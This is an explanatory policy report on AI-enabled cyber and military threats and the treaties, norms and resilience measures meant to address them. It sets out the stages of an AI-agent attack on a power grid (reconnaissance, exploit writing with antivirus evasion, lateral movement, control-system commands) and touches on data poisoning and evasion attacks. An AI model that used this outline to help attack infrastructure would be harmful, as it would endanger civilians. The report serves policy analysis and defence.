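# International norms and resilience measures against AI-enabled cyber and military threats

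## The threats and the tools for managing them

States face two kinds of security risk from artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems can plan or carry out cyberattacks, and the military use of AI may kill the wrong people or make a crisis escalate into war more quickly. Governments, international bodies and researchers have proposed remedies ranging from treaties to backup generators for hospitals. Most are either international norms or resilience measures. International norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, some of which are legally binding. Resilience measures limit the harm when a state or a criminal ignores those norms.

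In an invented example, two neighbouring countries, Arden and Brevia, dispute a border district. One January, Arden's intelligence service instructs an AI agent to cut the power to Brevia's capital. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using software tools. The power grid is part of Brevia's critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger society, which also include water, hospitals and payments.

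### The stages of a cyber operation

Attackers rarely get from the internet to a circuit breaker in one step. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which attackers pick a target, look for its weaknesses, develop a means of attack, use it, and then keep their access until they have what they came for. Specialists divide the process into more stages, but these five are enough to follow Arden's agent.

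During reconnaissance, the agent finds out which of the electricity company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, who the company's engineers are and what they write about their work. Much of this is reading and sorting, which attackers started using AI for early. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judged in 2025 that they were "almost certainly already using AI" for it. In laboratories, AI systems have also probed networks for weak points by themselves, which is the more technical part of reconnaissance.

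Next the agent needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. AI is good at finding these. Bengio and colleagues cite the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one system found by itself 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and some that they had not. AI systems that can find flaws by reading a program's source code do not reliably find them without it, and Arden may well not have the source code of Brevia's control software. But the agent may not need to find a new flaw, because old industrial equipment often lacks patches, the software updates that remove vulnerabilities. The NCSC's chief, whose remarks the think tank RUSI printed in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, warned that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology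 at scale.

An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability. The agent writes the code and disguises it to avoid detection by antivirus software. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. More than two-thirds of these users used the model to help build attack tools, mostly malware, and an even larger share used it to help evade defences. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. A developer can ban such users, but it cannot ban anyone who runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. The agent may also do without an exploit and write to an engineer as a colleague would, asking for a password.

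The agent probably starts on an office computer, such as one in the billing department. To reach the control room, it must steal more passwords, give itself administrator rights and move from computer to computer, which specialists call lateral movement. It cannot prepare all of this in advance because it is working in a live network it has not seen before. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used AI for lateral movement, yet Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a dangerous user by their own scoring method. Over the year, they also saw a modest shift from building tools towards working inside networks that attackers had already entered.

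The last stage is theft or damage. A spy copies files and uses AI to help sort them. Arden wants damage, so its agent must send commands to the industrial control system, the computers that open and close the breakers. A news brief, *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on such a system, succeeding in about three in ten attempts.

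Until recently, AI systems struggled to link the stages of an attack. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described systems that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Newer models have overcome that limit, at least in simulation. In December Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network, and its designers left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. However, the institute had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An agent can therefore do part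 of every stage, and it can do them in sequence against an unwatched network. The test does not show how it would fare against alert defenders.

Much of the threat depends on scaffolding, the code and tools that let a model move from one stage of an attack to the next. The most dangerous user Guru and colleagues studied employed no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk users; the difference was that an agent linked them together. Real attackers increasingly work this way, though Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that, in the NCSC's view, they exploit old weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly forecasts that AI will probably not change hostile actors' aims, but will increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue them.

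### Military AI and how it goes wrong

When the lights go out in Brevia's capital, military officers use their army's own AI to work out what is happening. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), includes supply, maintenance and training among the military uses of AI, and many of these don't involve weapons. Four other uses more directly affect who dies and whether a war starts.

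In intelligence analysis, AI systems sift satellite images, sensor data and intercepted messages for patterns that people would miss or find too late. These systems can make mistakes because they learn from examples, and military examples are often scarce, incomplete or unbalanced. If the training data don't account for places where civilians customarily carry arms, a model may mark those civilians as threats. If nearly all the fighters in the data are men, it may mistake a civilian man for a fighter. A system that passes its tests in a desert may also fail in snow. An enemy can cause errors deliberately, either by slipping false examples into the training data (data poisoning) or by manipulating what the system's sensors pick up in the field so that it misclassifies an object (an evasion attack). An Ardenian agent that had reached Brevia's military networks could do more harm by causing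 such errors than by cutting the power.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that software could combine blast radius, population density and timing to advise whether a strike would be lawful, which could spare lives. The danger is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without question, although some officers make the opposite mistake and ignore sound advice. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a combat drone whose image model mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and sends the error to a remote command. If an officer there approves a strike after a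 glance at the screen, a person has made the decision but has exercised little human control, the degree to which people understand, direct and can stop a system's use of force. It may also be impossible to reconstruct afterwards why the model misclassified the buses.

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Autonomy appeals to armies partly because it can let a drone keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link to its operator. Such a weapon can make all the errors described above with nobody there to catch them, and its speed adds another danger. If Arden and Brevia both station automatic systems along the border, one shot may trigger return fire within microseconds, and then further fire, before any commander hears of it. Some analysts call this a "flash war". It is an extreme form of escalation, which means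 a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not.

This can happen without any malfunction. Puscas points out that clashes in disputed territory rarely grow into wars, because each side expects the other's commanders to show some flexibility and look for a way out. An automatic response may leave no room for such flexibility. She also warns that armies afraid of falling behind their rivals may cut testing short.

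In nuclear forces, AI could help interpret early-warning data or carry information through the command system. Secrecy makes much of the debate speculative, as Persi Paoli and colleagues concede. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to use AI in the launch decision itself. AI could fail here in the same ways as it does elsewhere, but with far worse consequences. There are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train a model on, so its designers must rely on tests and simulations. Leaders who received a false alarm would have only minutes to decide and little chance to question it.

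These technologies will spread beyond states. Armed groups can adapt commercial and open-source AI, and as military-grade systems become common, more of them will reach the illegal market. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore want governments to track each system throughout its life, including its disposal. An agreement between Arden and Brevia would do little to restrain a militia with modified drones.

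### Five tools and one blackout

If Arden's agent succeeds, a million people lose power while Arden's troops are on exercise near the border, and Brevia's government does not know whom to blame. Attribution, establishing who carried out an attack and for whom, may take weeks. Treaties, norms and deterrence would have had to influence Arden's leaders before the attack. Confidence-building measures matter most in the next few hours, and resilience determines how long the blackout lasts.

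A binding treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it. If Arden and Brevia belonged to a treaty against attacks on civilian power grids, Arden could not claim that the law was unclear, and Brevia would have firm grounds for demanding compensation and asking others to impose sanctions. Some of Arden's own lawyers and officers might have refused to take part in the attack. The main weakness of such a treaty is that compliance is hard to verify. An attack agent is a set of files, which inspectors cannot count the way they count missiles, and defenders use many of the same methods to test their own networks. A treaty also covers only the weapons or attacks it names. One on autonomous weapons would not apply to the blackout, although it would govern the armed drones that Brevia might send in reply. Some states doubt that military AI needs new law, because they consider existing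 IHL sufficient if armies take proper steps to obey it.

A voluntary norm is an expectation that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. Suppose Arden had publicly accepted a norm against disabling other countries' critical infrastructure. Brevia could point to that commitment and gather other governments to condemn the attack, but it could not take Arden to court for breaking the norm itself. Because voluntary norms are not legally binding, states can usually agree on them sooner and bring in more countries. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose starting with shared principles for military AI and developing them into voluntary norms, while leaving states free to negotiate binding rules for particular uses.

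A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step such as a hotline, notification or visit that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union took such steps during the Cold War, and the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki conference of 1975. For military AI, UNIDIR's researchers have suggested that states notify each other of certain exercises and report accidents and near misses. In the blackout example, advance notice of Arden's exercise would give Brevia's generals a reason not to mistake the troops for an invasion force, and a hotline would let them ask Arden directly. Arden might lie because it caused the blackout. Puscas lists deception among the known weaknesses of CBMs, along with selective compliance and changes in domestic politics. The hotline would be most useful if a criminal gang, not Arden, had cut the power.

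Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Brevia might have threatened sanctions, or a blackout in Arden's own capital. Such a threat works only if Arden expects Brevia to identify it as the attacker. If Arden attacks anyway, Brevia must either drop the threat or escalate by carrying it out. A gang with an open-weight model and no territory is even harder to threaten. Many who rely on deterrence also want their country to keep a technological lead. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor with a commercial interest in the matter, calls in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) for the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch", a lasting superiority in both attack and defence.

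Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, in this case from AI-enabled attacks. Brevia's electricity company could have kept its control network separate from its office computers, so that the agent could not get beyond the billing system. Even without that separation, engineers who had practised closing breakers by hand could have restored power in hours instead of days, while hospitals ran on generators. These measures work against any attacker and don't depend on a promise from Arden, but they cost money every year, including the many years without an attack. They may also deter attacks, since an attack that achieves little is hardly worth the effort.

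### The forums

No single body deals with all of these threats. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, and a group of government experts has met under it since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are generally not binding. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 widened the debate from weapons to military AI as a whole. The UN Global Mechanism on information and communications technology (ICT) security is a permanent forum where all UN members discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023, take place outside the UN and include companies and researchers as well as governments.

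### The rival views and what divides them

Supporters of binding treaties think that some uses of AI are dangerous enough to need a legal prohibition. Others prefer voluntary norms that can spread now, because they expect rivals either not to sign a treaty in time or to sign and cheat. A third group has the more modest aim of keeping rivals from misunderstanding each other, without restricting the weapons themselves. Advocates of a technological lead rely on strength for security. Advocates of resilience assume that some attacks will get through despite any agreements or threats of retaliation, and some of them want to give defenders the strongest AI before attackers can have it. Many governments combine several of these views, but they still have to decide where to put their money and diplomatic effort. That choice depends largely on three disputed questions.

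Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But the models that help attackers find flaws can also help software owners find them, and Bengio and colleagues think the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models and which research to fund. If attackers keep the advantage, resilience becomes more expensive and the case for restraining or deterring them grows stronger.

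Hotlines and limits on autonomy are urgent if the main effects of military AI are speed and automation bias, which would make escalation more likely. But if AI mainly helps commanders see more clearly and strike more accurately, strict limits could lead to more deaths.

The value of a treaty on AI depends partly on whether states keep rules that are hard to verify. If they do not, the treaty constrains only honest governments, and strength and resilience are safer investments. If concern for reputation or fear of retaliation in kind is enough to make most states comply, even an unverifiable promise has value. The history of confidence-building measures offers some evidence for both views. According to Puscas, their voluntary character has made them harder to verify but has also, at times, given states a reason to take part and comply.

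## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have come closer to having their own treaty than any other military use of AI. The best-known advocates outside government are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is the guardian of IHL, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Among governments, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the call, and many more agree with them in general terms. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Stop Killer Robots' research arm, Automated Decision Research, counts 130 states that have at some point expressed support for a legally binding instrument.

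### Why supporters want new law

States wrote international humanitarian law for commanders who weigh one attack at a time. The rule on proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula defines "excessive", so an officer has to judge it for a particular building at a particular hour. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon makes that judgement early and in general terms, without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike or who will be nearby. According to the legal news site Jurist, most governments at the November 2026 conference of member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held that the laws of war were not made for automated targeting decisions.

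Supporters also fear that no one will be held responsible for the deaths. Suppose one of Brevia's drones, flying without an operator, destroys a bus full of civilians. The officer who launched it did not choose the bus and may have had no reason to expect the mistake. The engineers who trained its image model may not have known about the border dispute. Criminal courts mostly punish people for harm they intended or knowingly risked, so a prosecutor might find no one to charge, even if Brevia as a state owed compensation. Human Rights Watch has warned of such accountability gaps for years. Just before the conference, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) added that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

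The case for binding rules rests on what happens in wartime. An army short of soldiers, with the enemy jamming its radio links, has strong reason to let its drones choose their own targets. A defence minister can quickly drop a voluntary pledge, but leaving a treaty usually requires formal notice, and by then the treaty's rules may be part of the country's criminal law and its officers' training. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine, and that press reports link military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. These examples are good evidence that war creates demand for such weapons, but weaker evidence that a treaty would have held where a pledge did not.

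Supporters of a treaty also argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it would choose more accurately than a soldier. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed for rules, warning that the world was close to crossing what they called a moral red line. Better technology might resolve the worry about proportionality but not this moral objection, which is why many supporters want some weapons banned however well they perform.

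### The two-tier proposal

Few governments want to ban every weapon that can act by itself. The usual two-tier proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest. The most detailed written version is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which the group's chair kept revising after each round of talks. The December 2025 version sets out both tiers, although the experts agreed to it only provisionally.

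The first step is to decide which weapons the rules cover. The text uses essentially the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but clarifies that a weapon still counts if a person specified the type of target beforehand or if the army uses it only to damage objects.

The first tier consists of prohibitions. Armies may never use an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, that is inherently indiscriminate, or that for any other reason they cannot use in compliance with IHL. They also may not use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Whether this second prohibition applies depends on the situation, so a weapon might be legal at sea and illegal in a town. No one may direct an autonomous weapon at civilians. States could not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they need for training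 and developing countermeasures.

Everything else falls into the second tier, where armies may use the weapon under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the text, commanders should achieve this by limiting the types of target, the duration of the mission, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out on its own. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's approval, for example by learning during operation, and people must be able to switch it off in time or rely on it to disable itself. Before using the weapon, states should test it in realistic conditions, review its legality and train its operators, including against automation bias.

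The draft's prohibitions are worded as prohibitions, but most of its limits are worded as steps that states "should" take, which diplomats normally read as advice. If governments turned this draft into a treaty word for word, much of the second tier might not bind anyone.

The first tier is also narrower than campaigners want. Most of its prohibitions cover things that IHL already forbids. Stop Killer Robots wants to add a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, which it complains the expert group has not dealt with. It also prefers the phrase "meaningful human control", and worries that the focus on complying with existing law plays down the wider importance of such control. Some governments share these concerns. In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, participants in informal consultations objected that earlier wording on predictability, traceability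 and reliability had been dropped from the draft, and one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any that don't allow human control.

### Two loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose Brevia has two types. One homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. The other uses a camera and an image model to detect armed people. Both attack without first getting an operator's approval, so both meet the draft's definition.

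The radar hunter would probably be legal, within limits. A military radar is a military object, and its signal is fairly distinctive. Before launch, a Brevian officer could confine the drone for two hours to a 20-by-20-kilometre box in an area where Arden is known to keep air defences and few civilians live. One drone can make only one attack, but if Brevia launched fifty, the officer would also need to cap the number of strikes. The drone would need a way to abort, such as a command from the ground or a timer that makes it crash harmlessly when the two hours are up.

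Without those limits, launching the same drone could be illegal. If it searched a whole province for three days, Arden might move a radar into a hospital car park, and the drone would strike without detecting the hospital. It might also mistake a civilian airport's radar for a military one. The officer could no longer anticipate the effects, so the launch would breach the first tier even though the weapon itself was allowed. Supporters emphasise limits on time and area because a judgement made before launch becomes less reliable the longer the drone searches and the more ground it covers.

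The drone that targets people raises harder problems than one that targets radars, because whether an attack on a person is lawful depends on things a camera may not show. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect livestock. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and IHL protects soldiers in both cases. Stop Killer Robots would therefore ban this drone outright, wherever Brevia used it.

The rolling text is less clear. The first tier would prohibit the drone if it could not tell fighters from civilians anywhere. But Brevia could reply that it uses the drone only over a trench line that civilians left months ago, and that it has tested the image model on people with raised hands. The clause on using autonomous weapons only against "military objects" is advice, worded with "should", and although it might seem to rule out human targets, Brevia's lawyers could argue that it allows any lawful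 military target. So a treaty based on this draft could let the government that owns the people hunter decide whether it is legal, which is the outcome the campaign most wants to avoid.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that IHL already governs autonomous weapons in full, whatever the technology, and the rolling text itself affirms this. If Brevia cannot use a weapon without hitting civilians indiscriminately, using it is already illegal. An officer who launches one recklessly is already responsible, because IHL places duties on states and people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. Governments that take the law seriously can review each new weapon before they field it. Special rules for one technology could also become outdated quickly, or stop armies from adopting systems that would spare civilians.

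Russia takes this position, and has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Other states support the expert group's work only if it creates no new legal obligations. In September 2026, Turkey supported the group's report only on the understanding that its references to control set no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument, according to a UN transcript.

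Supporters reply that existing law is not enough if nobody agrees on what it requires. Does IHL require Brevia to limit the radar hunter to two hours, or would two days be acceptable? Must a person be able to call it off? Each army can answer these questions for itself and keep its legal reviews secret, so two governments could both claim to obey the law while following very different practices. A treaty could settle at least some of the answers in advance. IHL already covered all weapons when states created the CCW, but general rules did not seem enough, so they negotiated five protocols on particular weapons.

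Opponents have a fair point in principle about accountability, and the rolling text states that people remain responsible. But that statement helps little if investigators cannot find out who should have foreseen the error. A treaty that required limits on where and when the weapons operate would give investigators something firmer to check, because an officer who ignored the limits would have broken a specific rule. It would not close the accountability gap completely, since an officer could respect every limit and still launch a drone that kills the wrong person.

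Opponents are right that the first tier, as drafted, adds little to existing law, but this is an argument against the draft, not against having a treaty. The more a treaty bans or limits beyond current law, the stronger the case for it, but the harder it is to get military powers to accept it. This problem repeatedly hindered the negotiations in Geneva.

### From the first talks to November 2026

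The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework convention. The main treaty contains few rules on particular weapons and leaves these to protocols that states can add later. The most recent protocol, adopted in 2003, covers unexploded and abandoned munitions. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision that all the others want.

Talks on autonomous weapons began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then set up the formal expert group. In 2023, the parties extended the group's work and gave it the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). This wording let governments write the content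 of a possible treaty while still disagreeing about whether they wanted one.

The Dutch chair produced the rolling text under this mandate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research counted 76 such states, including a majority (70) of the CCW's 128 parties. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Reaching consensus meant weakening the report, which *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as "heavily watered-down". Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and his articles are among the most detailed public accounts of the talks.

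Supporters turned next to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. The result was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because a government that wanted only a non-binding document could also vote for "an instrument".

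The Seventh Review Conference in November had two negotiating timetables to consider. The seven leading states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. Stop Killer Robots agreed with the seven states that one year was enough.

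When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had announced its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Løvold also reports that a clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

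In Løvold's account, that majority then gradually gave way. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, then a protocol again, and eventually an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates saw a version that still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both ideas. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

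The final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now produce a whole instrument instead of elements for one. Any state can still prevent agreement, and the instrument's legal force is as open as before, because states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

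Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward. Its foreign ministry stressed that progress remained possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). It conceded that the consensus rule had ruled out the binding mandate most states wanted, and that the main work still lay ahead. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners accused governments of settling for the lowest common denominator. These assessments differed because campaigners compared the result with what nearly a hundred states had asked for, while the Swiss considered what was possible under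 the consensus rule.

### Going around the consensus rule

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules must now pursue them elsewhere. They have several ways to do so, including one within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Seventy parties have already accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, which would be enough. But some of them may have meant negotiations that include Russia and the United States. It is also unclear whether a majority could adopt a protocol at the conference, since the CCW customarily adopts everything by consensus.

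The General Assembly offers a more certain way past a veto. A majority there can vote to start negotiations, and states that support the resulting treaty can join it. All UN members can take part, including those outside the CCW. The talks could also cover policing and border control, whereas the CCW deals only with armed conflict. The October vote doesn't prove that such a plan would pass, because those 163 states asked the CCW to negotiate, and some might refuse to move the talks to another forum.

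Finally, a group of willing governments could negotiate outside the UN. They could choose their own rules of procedure, invite only states that accept the aim of a binding treaty, and work as fast as they liked. Stop Killer Robots considers the choice of route less important than getting started, and argues that willing states must go ahead without those that don't want to take part.

The drawback of any of these routes is that some states may not join. The United States and Russia would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated over their objections, as they have with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Israel, which also voted against the October resolution, might do the same. The treaty might then cover many states that have few autonomous weapons but miss several that develop and use them. If Brevia joined and Arden did not, Brevia would have to scrap its people hunters while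 Arden kept its own, and Brevia's generals would object that this put them at a military disadvantage.

A treaty with fewer members could still do some good. Members would stop buying the banned weapons and could bar their companies from supplying parts for them. They could also ban autonomous weapons that target people, a measure that has little chance in the CCW. A text that Russia and the United States will accept in 2028 may bring in the main military powers but require little of them beyond what they already say the law demands. Supporters can negotiate in Geneva for the next two years while preparing an alternative, although each state that commits to the alternative gives opponents one less reason to compromise.

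## The case for voluntary norms in cyberspace

Governments have discussed rules for cyberattacks for much longer than rules for autonomous weapons, and have already agreed on some. In 2015 a UN expert group wrote eleven norms on how states should behave towards each other's computer networks, and the General Assembly endorsed them. The norms are not legally binding, and none mentions AI. The European Union, the United States, Japan, the Pacific island states and several African governments want states to put these norms into practice before anyone writes new ones. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba want to add new norms and would prefer a treaty.

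The norms are one of five pillars of what diplomats call the framework of responsible state behaviour. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) lists the others as a shared understanding of the threats, the agreement that international law applies in cyberspace, confidence-building measures, and capacity-building, which means helping states acquire the staff, laws and equipment they need to defend themselves.

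### Restraints and duties

Three of the eleven norms mainly restrain states. The best known is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. Arden's attack on Brevia's power grid is the kind of act the drafters had in mind. But the norm covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law, so a government that interprets those obligations narrowly can do the same with the norm.

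States should also not interfere with each other's emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims contain a cyberattack and repair the damage. A state should not use its own team to attack anyone either. If Arden did so, Brevia could no longer trust a warning from Arden's team. The last restraint is to respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.

The other eight norms are duties to act. States should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts, a duty diplomats call due diligence. They should protect their own critical infrastructure and respond to appropriate requests for help when another country's is attacked, including requests to stop an attack coming from their own territory. They should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, so that buyers can trust the products they install, and try to prevent the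 spread of malicious tools and hidden functions. They should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies. They should also cooperate to keep cyberspace stable, help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists, and consider all relevant information after an incident before they blame anyone.

The duty to help can work even when the attacker ignores every restraint. In June 2025 ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, encrypted Tonga's national health records, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of debates held in New York in July, Tonga describes how partners helped it restore the system. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly attributing the attack to an affiliate of a ransomware group.

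### Four norms and one AI agent

EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project, warns in *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* that AI introduces forms of autonomy that "strain norms written for human-directed conduct". Suppose Arden's agent runs on servers rented in a third country, Corland, and uses an open-weight model from a company in a fourth.

Corland's government probably knows nothing about the attack beforehand, because the agent has rented its machines through a reseller with a stolen card and looks like any other customer to the hosting company. The expert group that wrote guidance on the norms in 2021 did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks, so in practice a state usually learns of harmful activity when somebody tells it. South Africa takes this view in the United Nations transcript of the debate on international law, saying that a state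 that receives notice of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps against it. But a notice may take hours to get from Brevia's response team to Corland's and on to the hosting company. By then the agent may be running in another country, so Corland could comply fully with the norm without ever stopping an attack.

Governments could agree that due diligence includes making hosting companies check who rents their machines, though this would somewhat reduce privacy and burden small firms. Costa Rica and Vanuatu want the effort expected of a state to depend on its capacity. That is fair to poor countries, but it could reward a government for not looking for malicious activity on its territory. Ukraine accuses Russia of knowingly tolerating ransomware groups on its territory, which is worse than not looking, and Russia makes a similar accusation against Ukraine.

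The norm also refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states can commit. If a gang ran the agent for its own profit, Corland could argue that the norm did not apply, although Switzerland also invokes due diligence against safe havens for ransomware gangs. If Arden told the agent only to copy files and the agent cut the power by mistake, Arden could say that it never intended the damage. Brevia would reply that releasing an unpredictable agent into a control network is reckless, but the norm on critical infrastructure does not mention recklessness.

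Under the norm on reporting vulnerabilities, states should encourage reporting, but no one in particular has to report. Suppose that one of Brevia's engineers asks a commercial AI model to check the grid's control software, and it finds forty flaws. The engineer has a legal duty to report them only if Brevia's own law creates one. The engineer is still the best person to report them, because someone has to check that the flaws are real. The model's developer may have a record of the conversation, but customers would not want the developer reading their confidential code to look for things to report. If the developer ran the search itself, it should report the flaws as any other finder should.

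The norm is weakest when an intelligence service finds the flaw, because nothing in it clearly stops Arden from keeping the flaw secret for later use. AI makes such secrecy more dangerous, since if one model can find a flaw, others probably can too. Italy wants states to give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith and to promote coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a patch before publishing. Both proposals would suit AI-assisted research, but somebody must also pay the people who sort through the reports and write the patches.

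Whether a model developer belongs to the supply chain depends on whose supply chain it is. If Brevia's electricity company uses a model to balance its load, the developer is as much a supplier as the firm that made the circuit breakers. An enemy could poison the model's training data to plant the kind of hidden function the norm covers. In the norms debate, Switzerland listed data poisoning, the manipulation of AI systems and flaws in the supply chain as risks that states should discuss, according to the United Nations transcript.

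The company whose open-weight model Arden downloaded is not in Brevia's supply chain. The norm's clause on malicious tools comes closer to applying, but a general-purpose model with ordinary uses such as drafting letters is hardly a malicious tool. The developer's home government could therefore do nothing and still claim to comply with the norm. China wants a new norm that would put safeguards around the most advanced AI models. It also opposes what it calls politically motivated fragmentation of supply chains, a position that might make it harder for a country to exclude foreign developers it distrusts.

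After the blackout, Brevia has to work out whom to blame. Investigators have often treated skill as a clue, because few groups could take over an industrial control system and many of them worked for governments. If an AI agent supplies the skill, a gang with a rented server may look much like an intelligence service. Greece told the July session that the latest AI models make sophisticated attacks significantly easier to carry out, and the Netherlands warned that states hide behind proxies who use similar tools.

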